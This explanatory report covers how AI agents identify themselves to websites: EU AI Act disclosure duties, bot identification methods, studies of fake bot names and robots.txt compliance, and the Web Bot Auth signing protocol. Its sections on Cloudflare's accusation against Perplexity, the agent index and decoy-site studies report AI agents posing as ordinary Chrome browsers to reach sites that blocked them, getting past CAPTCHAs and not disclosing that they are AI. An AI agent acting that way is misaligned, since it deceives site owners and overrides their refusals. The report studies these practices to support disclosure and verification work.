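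Still, a court can more readily use a provision's purpose to interpret an unclear word than to require a second piece of information where the text requires only one. It would have particular reason for caution here, because a breach can cost millions of euros. The article therefore provides a firm basis for the duty to disclose the AI, but the duty to name the principal rests largely on the Commission's opinion, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle whether that second duty exists.

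Duquin and Fernhout similarly criticize the word "capable", because the article covers only systems "intended" to interact with people. Extending it to "capable" systems is easier to defend, since a company that sells an agent to write emails and negotiate contracts can hardly claim it didn't intend the agent to deal with people.

DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) and Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* say that agents must disclose whom they act for. The Commission's own questions and answers omit this duty, as does Duquin and Fernhout's discussion of agents. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also omits it, although it counts agents as interactive systems. None of these three sources rejects the duty, but a provider that relied on them would not know about it. A cautious provider would follow paragraph 31 of the guidelines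 anyway, because the Commission wrote them partly for the authorities that enforce the article.

The Commission doesn't explain whether the agent must give a full name or can just say "a private customer", or whom it should name when an employee uses it for her employer, so even a provider willing to comply would have to guess. Nadia has to give a name to book a table, but she may not want her assistant to give it to every restaurant it asks about nuts. Web Bot Auth takes the opposite approach for signed requests and has a rule against keys tied to individuals.

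### Labels, signatures and wallets

A signed web request doesn't satisfy Article 50(1) on its own. In paragraph 38, the European Commission rules out relying only on machine-readable marks such as metadata and watermarks, because people can't perceive them at the point of interaction. People can't perceive a signature in a request's headers either.

The paragraph also rules out notices that appear only in terms and conditions, technical statements such as "this system uses LLMs", and vague words such as "assistant". So the agent can't just sign its email "Nadia's assistant", because many people have human assistants. A label at the top saying "This email was written by an AI agent" would be enough, and the Commission gives a nearly identical example.

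A label is easy to read but also easy to fake, so the Commission suggests that agents disclose their AI identity "to the extent feasible in a verifiable manner". A footnote recommends digital wallets for this. An EU Digital Identity Wallet holds electronic attestations, which are statements about the holder that others can verify, and the proposed European Business Wallets could hold them too. According to the footnote, these attestations could be used to verify an agent's identity, attributes and authorisations.

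A procedure could work as follows, though the footnote doesn't describe one. An issuer that the restaurant trusts signs an attestation that the assistant acts for Nadia and may spend up to €80. The assistant presents the attestation with the booking, and the restaurant's software checks the issuer's signature and confirms that the attestation belongs to this assistant. The restaurant would learn that the visitor is an AI, whom it acts for and what it may do. The attestation could also name the operator. The restaurant would still have to decide how many requests to allow.

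This would be much better evidence than a name typed in an email, but the Commission offers it only as an example. It doesn't specify a format, who would issue attestations for agents, or how a restaurant would find out that Nadia had withdrawn her permission. The restaurant's software would also have to show the manager the result in words, because she couldn't see the attestation itself.

### Three cases

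When Nadia's assistant reads a shop's web pages, Article 50(1) doesn't require the operator to disclose anything to the shop. The assistant requests pages and a server returns them without a human taking part, so the reading fails the fourth test. The guidelines also exclude calls "between AI systems", but that exclusion doesn't apply here because an ordinary web server isn't an AI system. The result changes if the assistant opens the shop's chat window and an employee is reasonably likely to answer.

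*Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU AI Act*, which predates the final guidelines, argues for a much wider duty. It claims that Article 50 probably requires verifiable labels on agents' web requests and browser actions, because these are plausibly AI outputs and labels would help people distinguish AI activity from genuine human opinion. The argument is fairly strong when an agent posts a review that people will read, but weak when an agent only fetches a page. It also relies partly on the wording of Article 50(2), a separate rule on marking generated content.

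The email to the restaurant in Lisbon meets all four tests. The first message should carry an AI label and, under paragraph 31, state that the agent acts for Nadia. One prominent notice is usually enough for one person, but each new person must also be told. If the manager hands the correspondence to the chef, the chef must be told too, so it is simplest to label every email. If either of them asks whether a human is writing, the assistant must disclose that it is an AI.

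In the third case, the restaurant takes large bookings through a web form, and a clerk reads the entries the next day. It is harder to tell whether this counts as direct interaction. The guidelines list email as a way to interact, and an email can also wait overnight, but they describe direct interaction as "typically" happening in real time or nearly so.

Whether the clerk can answer the assistant matters more. If she replies to an address that the assistant reads, the form is the first message in an exchange, and the provider should treat it like an email. If she only copies the booking into a diary, there is arguably no interaction. The assistant usually can't tell whether she will reply, so it should disclose itself if a reply from a person is reasonably likely. DLA Piper paraphrases this threshold as wherever interaction is "possible", which would cover almost any form.

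The form would also reverse the usual problem with disclosure, because the clerk would learn who the principal is but not that an AI filled in the form. The assistant could say so in a comments box, but if the form accepts only a name, a date and a number of guests, it has nowhere to put a notice that the clerk would see. The guidelines don't cover this case. A restaurant could solve the problem by adding a box for agents to tick.

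### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €60 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €4 million risks up to €120,000. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate.

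National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible if the same company provides both the AI system and the general-purpose model behind it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office would therefore deal with Nadia's assistant if it came from a company that trains its own language model, while a national authority would be responsible if it came from a start-up that uses another company's model. The European Data Protection Supervisor handles enforcement for the EU's own institutions.

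No fine or investigation under Article 50(1) appears to have been made public by early December 2026. On 29 August, the AI Office used its new powers to send its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests concerned security, copyright and training data, not whether chatbots or agents disclose what they are.

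In July the European Commission had formally approved only the content of its draft guidelines on transparency, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the guidelines appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November. A voluntary code of practice covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content, but not Article 50(1). Providers of interactive systems can choose their own measures, taking the guidelines into account, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) notes that a grace period for marking generated content ended on 2 December. Article 50(1) had no grace period, so agents already on the market had to comply from August.

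Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority, so the manager could report an undisclosed agent even if she had lost no money, though she would first have to suspect that it was an agent. An authority doesn't have to wait for a complaint, because the duty concerns how a provider designs its system. It could sign up for the assistant, ask it to email a restaurant and check the email for the label.

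This would catch a careless company more easily than a fraudster who builds an agent to deceive people.

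## Names that bots give themselves, and how often they are false

Sites had to tell a search engine's crawler from a scraper long before anyone signed web requests. To identify a bot's operator, they have relied mainly on the name in the User-Agent header, the IP address that a request comes from, the domain name attached to that address, and secret keys agreed in advance. These methods differ in how easily an impostor can defeat them and in how much they burden an honest operator.

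### Four ways to recognise a bot

A bot's operator chooses the name that the bot sends in the User-Agent header of every request. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot for the crawler that collects its training data. This works when both parties are honest, because a site can write a rule for GPTBot and OpenAI's crawler can follow it. But the header doesn't prove who sent the request. A site also has to know which names to look for, and *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), a study of robots.txt files, compiled 63 names from four sources for AI bots alone.

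A published list of IP addresses is better evidence of a bot's identity than the name it gives itself, because a sender who forges an address won't receive the reply. The main risk is that an impostor sends requests from an address the site already trusts.

One operator's bot can easily pass as another's when sites identify bots by rented cloud addresses. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that the cloud provider publishes its addresses, an operator publishes the ones it rents, and little ties the operator's list to the company actually using the machines. Suppose an operator rents an address in March, lists it, and gives it up in May. If the operator forgets to update the list, the next tenant inherits the reputation of the operator's bot. If the operator lists the provider's whole range to save trouble, every other tenant in that range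 can pass as its bot.

An operator can avoid this by buying its own block of addresses, but Meunier and Major warn that this is expensive and slow and takes specialist knowledge. The buyer also has to investigate what previous owners did with the block. Networks generally won't carry traffic for a block of fewer than 256 addresses, so a start-up that needs two has to buy at least 256.

Reverse DNS lookup lets a site check a bot's identity without the operator having to publish a list of addresses. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into addresses, and a reverse lookup finds the name attached to an address. Whoever controls an address can attach any name to it, so the site then looks up that name and checks that it leads back to the same address, which only the domain's owner can arrange. If both lookups agree on a name ending in googlebot.com, the visitor is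 almost certainly Google's crawler.

The operator still needs addresses it doesn't share and a provider that lets it name them. Otherwise the lookup usually returns the cloud provider's name, and the restaurant learns nothing about the tenant. The lookups also take time, so a site may do them only when a visitor claims a well-known name.

A shared API key is the strongest evidence of the four. The site gives the operator a secret string to include in each request, and can attach a limit to it, such as 1,000 requests a day. A small operator can manage a key, but can't negotiate with every site it might visit. A key also works for anyone who copies it. Even if it never leaks, it can't settle a dispute about who sent a request, because the site knows the secret too and could have forged the request. Meunier and Major therefore forbid shared secrets in their draft for signed requests.

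### Agents in ordinary browsers

Nadia's assistant might run on her laptop and use her own browser. Its requests then carry the browser's usual User-Agent header and come from her home IP address, and neither is false. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that an agent built into a browser acts as the user, through the same links, buttons and form fields. The restaurant sees a customer's browser and has no list or lookup that would show whether Nadia or her assistant is clicking.

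A website may still be able to tell from the details that a visitor is a bot. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six AI agents and some older scraping tools to decoy websites between January and May 2026. Nine of the sites had defences, including robots.txt, Cloudflare's free bot blocking and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop machines). To succeed, an agent had to fill in and submit a three-field form. Some agents got past every defence.

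The researchers also recorded each visitor's "fingerprint", the combination of technical details that its software reveals, such as its fonts and the encryption methods it offers. With these fingerprints, they could tell all six agents from humans and from one another. Features intended to hide automation often made an agent easier to spot.

This is encouraging for sites, but the human traffic in the comparison came from the researchers' own machines. A restaurant's customers use old phones, unusual browsers and privacy add-ons, and we can't tell from the experiment how many of them a site would mistake for agents. A fingerprint also identifies the software, not the company or customer using it. If two people run the same agent on similar laptops, one to book a table and the other to hoard reservations, their fingerprints may be very similar.

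### Counting false names

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues looked for impostors in the logs of 36 websites at Duke University. The logs covered about 3.9 million requests from February and March 2025, grouped into about 762,000 visits. Most well-known bots each sent almost all their traffic from a single network. Microsoft's network, for example, accounted for 99.76% of GPTBot's traffic. When a bot made over 90% of its visits from one network, the researchers treated visits under its name from other networks as possible fakes.

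Possible fakes appeared under the names of 18 bots, but in small numbers. Of the 9,103 visits under Googlebot's name, 33 (0.4%) were suspicious. The figures were 381 of 15,132 (2.5%) for the Chinese search engine Baidu's crawler and 26 of 831 (3.1%) for a Skype tool that makes link previews. Most of the other bots had fewer than five suspicious visits.

Some of these visits were probably genuine. The method treats AhrefsBot as suspicious when it comes from a network named after Ahrefs, the company that runs the bot. Most of the suspicious networks for Baidu's crawler belong to large Chinese telecoms companies, which Baidu may well use. The method also misses some fakes. The AI company Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, normally comes from Amazon's cloud, so an impostor who rented a server there would look genuine.

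A bigger problem is that the university probably blocked many impostors before they reached the logs. Kim and colleagues believe that its security tools already checked visitors claiming to be well-known bots against lists of those bots' addresses. The percentages therefore cover only the fakes that got through, and a small restaurant's website without such tools could have a much higher share.

A bot can also hide by calling itself an ordinary browser, which makes it even harder to identify from a log. Known bots made 42% of the visits to Duke's sites. The other 58% came from people and from bots that looked like people or used obscure names, and the logs can't show how many visits each group made.

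*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify some of these visitors. The researchers built 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave each visitor different details. One visitor might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. Two months later, the researchers asked AI chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot answered "Los Angeles", its information probably came from the visitor that saw that version. They ignored single matches and estimated the chance of two accidental matches at around one in a million.

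Many of the 18 chatbots studied fetched pages through bots that identified themselves as ordinary browsers, and some rotated through many browser names. This is good evidence that the practice is common among chatbots, but it doesn't measure the share of all requests that carry a false name.

Some chatbots also repeated details that the sites had shown only to visitors calling themselves Googlebot. Those visits all came from Google's main network, so the visitor presumably was Googlebot. A restaurant that lets Googlebot read its site so that it appears in search results may therefore also be giving information to chatbots it never knowingly let in.

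### Which bots obey robots.txt

A rule in robots.txt can single out a bot only by the name it uses. Kim and colleagues tested whether bots obey such rules by changing the file on one busy site every two weeks. They began with almost no restrictions, then asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then to read only one directory, and finally to read nothing. The table shows the share of each bot type's behaviour that complied, weighted towards busier bots.

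| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds | Read one directory | Read nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI training-data crawlers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Crawlers for search-ranking tools | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Browsers running without a screen | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average of all nine types | 62% | 31% | 26% |

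Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. The averages support this, but the 62% figure for waiting between pages overstates compliance, because many bots already left 30 seconds between pages before the site asked them to, and a bot that made a single request from an address counted as fully compliant.

Some of the categories are also less informative than they look. The scores for AI assistants are identical to those of one bot, ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question. The 19% for search engines may be misleadingly low because it seems to include some of the eight bots, including Googlebot, that the university had exempted from the two stricter rules. Baidu's and DuckDuckGo's crawlers, for example, scored 0% and 2% under a ban that didn't apply to them.

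When the site banned them completely, GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazon's crawler requested only robots.txt. Bytespider, whose operator, ByteDance, doesn't promise to obey that file, scored 3% for compliance. The crawler from BrightEdge, a search-marketing company that does promise to obey it, scored zero.

These scores depend on the names being true, because an impostor's requests are attributed to the bot it imitates. Logs also don't show why a bot complied. Several bots never fetched robots.txt during a test but followed its rules anyway, either by chance or because they had a copy from elsewhere. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week, so a site's new rules may go unread by many of them for more than a week.

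Older evidence suggests that large companies' crawlers are more likely to follow robots.txt than the many small tools that fetch pages for users. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), seven of the nine AI crawlers that visited without being prompted followed robots.txt, but 20 of 23 third-party crawlers never fetched it.

A ban can also come too late to help a site, even if bots obey it. Seiden and colleagues took ten of their websites offline and banned all bots from the other ten. Neither step did much to stop chatbots from repeating pages that had already been indexed.

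### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

Perplexity runs an AI service that answers questions using web pages. In 2025 some of Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity could still read their sites, even though they had banned it in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Cloudflare investigated and published its accusation on 4 August in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025).

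Cloudflare's staff bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots from them in robots.txt, and also blocked Perplexity's declared bots. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it gave detailed answers about their content. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked the declared bot, another visitor arrived that claimed to be Chrome on a Mac. It used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list and switched between addresses and networks.

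Cloudflare estimated this disguised traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared bot. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. When it ran the same test on ChatGPT, the ChatGPT-User bot read robots.txt and stopped. The bot also stopped when it received a block page, and Cloudflare saw no disguised requests afterward.

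Perplexity replied that its assistant opens pages because a user has asked about them, which it considers different from crawling. iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* reports that Perplexity also accused Cloudflare of blaming it for up to 6 million unrelated daily requests from Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents. However, TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* describes Browserbase as a service that Perplexity uses.

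The Browserbase objection could undermine Cloudflare's estimate of the volume, because Cloudflare says it recognised the disguised crawler through machine learning and network signals but didn't publish enough for outsiders to check. The objection weakens the test with new domains much less. Hardly anyone else knew those sites existed, and Perplexity's answers included their content, so if Browserbase fetched the pages, it presumably did so for Perplexity.

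Perplexity's point about users is stronger. Cloudflare's staff did ask a question each time, so the test doesn't show that Perplexity was secretly copying sites in bulk. Roger Montti, a search-marketing writer, thought Perplexity made a strong case that Cloudflare was blocking legitimate traffic. But a request made for a real user can still carry a false name. Perplexity's argument supports exempting assistants from robots.txt, though it doesn't justify an assistant identifying itself as Chrome to get into a site that has refused it.

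Bots have a clear incentive to disguise themselves, since the disguised bot got the page that the declared one was refused. Browserbase argues in *Billions of agents, one internet* that agents will have to identify themselves, but will do so only if sites don't punish them indiscriminately for it. Browserbase sells browsers to agent developers, so it would benefit if sites were more lenient. Amazon has since taken Perplexity to court over Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, after complaining that Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

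### What operators publish about their agents

Few operators publish what sites need to recognise their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. Only seven had published both a stable User-Agent name and their IP ranges. Six openly used a name like Chrome's with household or local IP addresses. One product, Browser Use, advertised that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

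The researchers found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclose by default, to users or anyone else, that they are AI. For 16 agents, they found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how the agent gets access to websites.

Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, so these figures reflect only what companies document. Some agents may identify themselves even though their makers don't say so. The researchers invited every company to correct its entry, but only four gave substantive comments. Thirteen of the 30 agents are tools for automating office work. Some of these reach the web through another company's scraper or search service, so their makers may have no crawler of their own to describe.

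ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 with documented cryptographic signatures on its requests.

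## How a signed web request works

Web Bot Auth lets a site check which operator's key signed a request, even if the site and the operator have never had any contact. Each signed request includes the address where the site can find the operator's public key.

The protocol builds on RFC 9421, a general standard for signing web messages, which the IETF published in February 2024. RFC 9421 explains how to sign chosen parts of a request and check the signature, but each application has to decide which parts to sign and how a site finds the key. Meunier and Major make those decisions for bots in their draft of 1 September 2026, which changed several rules from their 6 August version.

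### Publishing a key

The operator of Nadia's assistant starts by generating a key pair. It keeps the private key where the assistant can use it for signing, and publishes the public key in a file called a key directory. The file always has the same path on the operator's domain, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, so a site that knows the domain can find it. If the operator owns assistant.example, its directory might look like this:

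```
{"keys": [{
  "kty": "OKP",
  "crv": "Ed25519",
  "kid": "poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U",
  "x": "JrQLj5P_89iXES9-vFgrIy29clF9CC_oPPsw3c5D0bs",
  "use": "sig"
}]}
```

The `x` entry is the public key, `kty` and `crv` give its type, and `use` marks it as a key for signatures. The `kid` is a 43-character code computed from the public key, and requests use it to refer to the key. Anyone can recompute the code, so a site doesn't have to trust the operator's labelling. This key comes from the examples in RFC 9421, and its private half is also published. Meunier and Major therefore forbid its use in real systems and advise sites to reject it.

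Sites fetch the operator's directory with automated requests. If the operator's bot protection blocks those requests, the sites can't check the operator's signatures.

### An example request

Suppose that at noon (UTC) on 1 October 2026 the assistant requests the restaurant's page of free tables:

```
GET /tables HTTP/1.1
Host: restaurant.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
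    "signature-agent";key="sig1")
    ;created=1790856000
    ;expires=1790856060
    ;keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U"
    ;nonce="p4Xc9TqL"
    ;tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:bm90LWEtcmVhbC1zaWduYXR1cmU=:
```

The assistant sends the Signature-Input header as one line, and the line breaks here are only for readability. The Signature header's value is a placeholder, and a real signature from this type of key has 88 characters.

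| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `GET /tables` | The assistant wants to fetch the page at this path |
| `Host` | The site that it is asking |
| `Signature-Agent` | Where the operator publishes its keys |
| `sig1` | A label that links the three signature headers, since a request can have several signatures |
| The list in brackets | The parts of the request that the signature covers, in order |
| `created` | When the assistant signed, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
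| `expires` | When the signature stops being valid, here a minute later |
| `keyid` | The code of the key, as in the directory |
| `nonce` | A random string for one use, which helps a site spot a reused signature |
| `tag` | A fixed value that separates these signatures from those of other applications |
| `Signature` | The signature itself, between colons |

The assistant could leave out `nonce`, `@method` and `@path` and still follow the protocol. It must include the other fields, but it may use the full address (`@target-uri`) instead of `@authority`. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. A shorter period gives a thief less time to reuse a signature, but one that lasts only seconds can fail if the two computers' clocks differ.

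### The text that the assistant signs

A signature covers an exact sequence of characters, but a request can change slightly on its way to a site. A server in between may add headers or put them in a different order. The assistant and the site therefore each build the same short text from the request, which RFC 9421 calls the signature base. It has one line for each part in the brackets, and a last line for the details of the signature itself:

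```
"@method": GET
"@authority": restaurant.example
"@path": /tables
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://assistant.example"
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1")
    ;created=1790856000
    ;expires=1790856060
    ;keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U"
    ;nonce="p4Xc9TqL"
    ;tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The indented text again belongs to a single line, so the signature base has five lines. An @ marks anything that isn't an ordinary header.

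1. `@method` is the type of request. A signature for GET, which fetches a page, doesn't work for POST, which sends data such as a completed form.
2. `@authority` is the site's host name. If another site receives this request and passes it on to a second restaurant, the check fails there.
3. `@path` is the page. The signature doesn't work for `/menu`.
4. `signature-agent` is the operator's address, and `key="sig1"` picks out the entry with that label. This line stops anyone from replacing the address with another operator's.
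5. `@signature-params` repeats everything after `sig1=` in the Signature-Input header.

The assistant signs this text with its private key. It doesn't send the text, because the site can rebuild it from the request. If someone changed `expires` to a time the next day, the fifth line of the rebuilt text would differ from the one the assistant signed, and the check would fail. An exact copy of the request would still pass until 12:01 unless the site tracked nonces.

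An operator can choose how much each signature covers. A signature over only `@authority` and `signature-agent` works for every page of the restaurant's site, and for any type of request, until it expires. Adding `@path` limits the signature to one path but doesn't cover the part of the address after the question mark. If the assistant requests `/tables?date=2026-10-03&guests=8`, somebody could change the date or the number of guests without breaking the signature. The operator can prevent this by signing `@target-uri`, which covers the full address, but the signature then fails if a server in between reorders the parameters. Signing the date and the number of guests separately is more robust.

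When the assistant pays the £80 deposit, the amount is in the body of the request, below the headers, and none of these parts covers the body. To protect the amount, the assistant must add a header called Content-Digest, which holds a short code computed from the body, and sign that header too. Meunier and Major don't require this, because most bots only fetch pages and an operator would have to hold each body in memory to compute the code before sending it. That is sensible for crawlers, but an assistant that spends money should sign the digest, because otherwise its signature remains valid if someone changes £80 to £800. Encryption protects the amount only as far as the first server that decrypts the request, which may not be the restaurant's own.

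### How the site checks it

The restaurant's server receives the request and does the following:

1. It reads the three signature headers and looks for the tag `web-bot-auth`. If it can't make sense of the headers, it may reject the request as malformed.
2. It looks for a stored copy of the key with this `keyid` for assistant.example. If it has none, it can fetch the operator's directory.
3. It rebuilds the five lines from the request as it arrived.
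4. It uses the public key to check that the signature matches the text.
5. It checks that the signature hasn't expired and, if the restaurant wants the extra protection, that it hasn't seen the nonce before.

The server usually has to fetch the directory only on the assistant's first visit, because it can store the keys for later requests. But the visitor chooses the directory's address, so a hostile visitor could point the server to an enormous file or to a machine inside the restaurant's network. Meunier and Major advise sites to limit the size and duration of each fetch and to refuse private network addresses.

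In step 2, the server must look up the key by both its `keyid` and the operator's address. Suppose a scraper signs a request with its own key and gives its own address, so the server fetches and stores that key. The scraper then signs a second request with the same key but gives assistant.example as its address. A server that looks up keys by `keyid` alone would find the stored key, accept the signature and attribute the request to the operator of Nadia's assistant. That operator couldn't prevent this by changing its directory, because the server would never fetch it.

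The check has three possible results. A request is verified if everything matches, invalid if something doesn't, and unverified if the server can't determine which, for example because the operator's directory is offline. Meunier and Major recommend treating an unverified request as neither good nor bad and leaving it to the site's existing bot detection.

### Where the site looks for keys

The Signature-Agent header can point to keys in three ways, and a `type` label shows which one applies. The example has no label, so the site uses the default, `directory`. It takes the domain from the header, adds the fixed path and fetches the key directory.

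With `jwks_uri`, the header contains the full address of a key file, which can be anywhere on a domain. This suits an operator that already publishes keys for another purpose. With `cimd`, the header contains the address of a Client ID Metadata Document, which either contains the keys or gives their address. This document describes a program to services that use OAuth, a widely used standard for granting programs access to accounts.

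The choice affects whether the key reliably ties a bot to the domain's owner. Internet standards reserve the directory's path for whoever runs the domain, so a key found there has the owner's backing. The other addresses aren't reserved, so if a hosting company lets customers publish files on its domain, a customer could put a key file at one of them. A site that treated the domain as the operator would then wrongly attribute the customer's bot to the hosting company.

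A site can log, limit or block a bot by the address of its keys, whatever type of address that is. But the site needs a domain to match a crawler to a name in robots.txt or to rely on other signed information about the bot.

The site ignores anything after a question mark when it uses the key file's address as an identifier. Otherwise an operator could add `?a=1` and then `?a=2` to the same address and appear to be a different bot each time.

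*HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026) proposes a separate header for delivering keys. It could carry a key within the request, or a chain of certificates like those that identify secure websites. The August version of Web Bot Auth let operators use this header if they needed it, but the September version leaves the subject to that proposal.

### Replacing a key

Operators should replace their keys from time to time. To avoid interruption, the operator adds the new key to its directory before using it, and removes the old key only once it has expired. The directory's address doesn't change, so a restaurant that recognised the assistant before the switch still recognises it afterwards.

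After an operator removes a key from its directory, sites that stored a copy can still accept it. In the draft's example, sites may store the directory for 86,400 seconds, so a site could accept the old key for up to a day after its removal. The protocol has no quicker way to cancel a stolen key.

If the site fetches the directory and the key is missing, it must stop using its stored copy of the key. If the directory doesn't load, the site must keep the copy. Otherwise, one failure at the operator could prevent every site from checking the operator's signatures.

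Companies already circulate lists of bots' IP addresses and could do the same with keys. A restaurant that gets the assistant's key from such a list may link it to assistant.example only if the entry includes proof from the operator. The operator can provide this proof by signing its own directory with each key in it. The signature covers the domain and the directory's contents, so nobody can pass the directory off as another company's or add a key to it.

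### When a site asks for a signature

A bot can wait to sign until a site requests a signature. The site can refuse an unsigned request with the error code 403 and add a header called Accept-Signature that lists what the bot should sign. The bot can then sign and try again, which adds one exchange.

The restaurant can also supply its own nonce, as Meunier and Major suggested in the August version, so that only a signature made after the restaurant's reply would pass. If a signature turns up more often than the restaurant allows, the restaurant can answer with 429 (too many requests) and ask for a new signature.

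### Checking at the site or in front of it

Many sites use a content delivery network, such as Cloudflare's, whose servers receive requests first and pass them on to the site. Either the network or the site can check the signatures.

A site that checks signatures itself keeps control and doesn't have to trust anyone else, but it has to install software, fetch directories and perhaps store nonces. The restaurant's owner is unlikely to do any of this. A network can do it for thousands of sites and store each operator's keys only once, so its customers get the check without any work. The IETF group's charter warns against bottlenecks, which central checking could create.

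If the network and the restaurant both want to check the signature, the network has to leave the signed parts unchanged. A network often changes the host name or path before it passes on a request, and then the restaurant's server can't rebuild the same five lines. Alternatively, the network can check the signature and send the result to the restaurant over a private channel, in which case the restaurant trusts the network's result instead of checking the signature itself.

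Meunier and Major put the signature in the request's headers partly because headers pass through intermediate servers. A check built into the encrypted connection would end at the first server that decrypts it. Headers also work with the tools that sites already use to inspect traffic.

Signing makes each request longer and gives the site extra calculations to do. With a full-length signature, the three headers in the example add about 370 characters to each request. Modern versions of HTTP can replace a repeated header with a short reference, but each new signature is different, so the bot has to send it in full. An operator could avoid this by reusing one signature, but anybody who saw it could reuse it as well, so Meunier and Major advise against it. A busy site can reduce its calculations by checking one signature and then giving the bot a temporary pass, like the cookie that keeps a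 person logged in, though a thief could steal the pass too.

### Agents that rent a browser

Nadia's assistant might work through a browser that another company runs in the cloud. Both companies can sign the same request under separate labels. The assistant signs first, and the browser company then adds a signature that covers both the request and the assistant's signature.

If the browser company signs the assistant's signature, it must also sign every part of the request that the assistant signed. Otherwise someone could move both signatures to a different request, and the browser company's signature would still pass. If the browser changed any of those parts, the company must not sign the assistant's signature.

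The restaurant checks each signature separately. If both pass, it has evidence that the browser company forwarded a request carrying the assistant's signature, but it doesn't know whether the assistant's operator authorized the browser company to act for it. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a future document.

### From two drafts to a working group

Thibault Meunier, an engineer at Cloudflare, published the first two drafts on 15 April 2025. One described the key directory and the Signature-Agent header, and the other explained how crawlers could use them. Meunier (2025) announced the drafts on an IETF mailing list with a working demonstration, in which a Chrome extension signed requests and two kinds of server checked them.

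Dennis Jackson, another member of the list, asked whether a bot needed a new signature for every request. He argued that if the signature names the site and the connection is encrypted, only parties that the site trusts should see it. Meunier agreed that this reduced the risk of impersonation, and pointed out that the nonce was optional. Jackson's argument works well for a site that receives its traffic directly, but it is weaker if several companies' servers handle the request, because each company could reuse the signature.

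Jackson also asked why Meunier hadn't used DPoP, an existing OAuth extension that lets a program prove it holds a key. Meunier accepted that DPoP could work but preferred RFC 9421, because nobody was yet sure which parts of a request bots should sign, and RFC 9421 already has rules for putting any of them into a standard form. The later drafts support that choice, since they added ways to sign the path, the query string (the part of the URL after the question mark) and other headers.

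The IETF set up an exploratory group in June 2025 and approved its charter on 23 October, according to IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* (2025). The charter covers crawlers for search engines and AI training, web archives, tools that look for broken links, and agents that read or use websites for people. IETF's *WG Action* (2025), which announced the group, limits the group's work to sites that mainly serve humans.

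The charter excludes work on end users, bots' intentions, bots that don't take part, communication between agents, and access to interfaces built only for programs. It also excludes tracking bots' reputations, so the group can give the restaurant a reliable way to recognise Nadia's assistant but won't build a shared record of how the assistant behaved at other restaurants.

### Missed deadlines and a changing draft

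Under its charter, the group was due to send two standards to the committee that approves IETF standards by the end of April 2026, one for authenticating bots and one for giving sites more information about them. Advice on running the system was due by the end of August. In early September, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page still listed no document for any of the three.

The group missed the April deadline for authentication by at least four months. It did not adopt Meunier and Major's draft until 1 September 2026, and it still had to discuss the draft before the committee could consider it. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) is a possible basis for the second standard. It describes a file in which an operator can publish a bot's identity, purpose, keys and expected rate of requests. In September it was still a proposal from individual engineers. The protocol draft has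 an appendix of operating advice, but the charter calls for a separate document.

The protocol itself changed a good deal over the summer. In June, Meunier and Major still presented it as an informational document. The August version put it on the path to becoming a standard, merged the two original drafts, and made the address of the keys, rather than the key itself, the bot's identifier. The September version then changed these rules:

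| Subject | 6 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent header | Recommended | Compulsory |
| Nonce | Recommended, with 64 random bytes | Left to RFC 9421 |
| Key address that redirects elsewhere | Site should limit the number of redirects | Site must not follow automatically |
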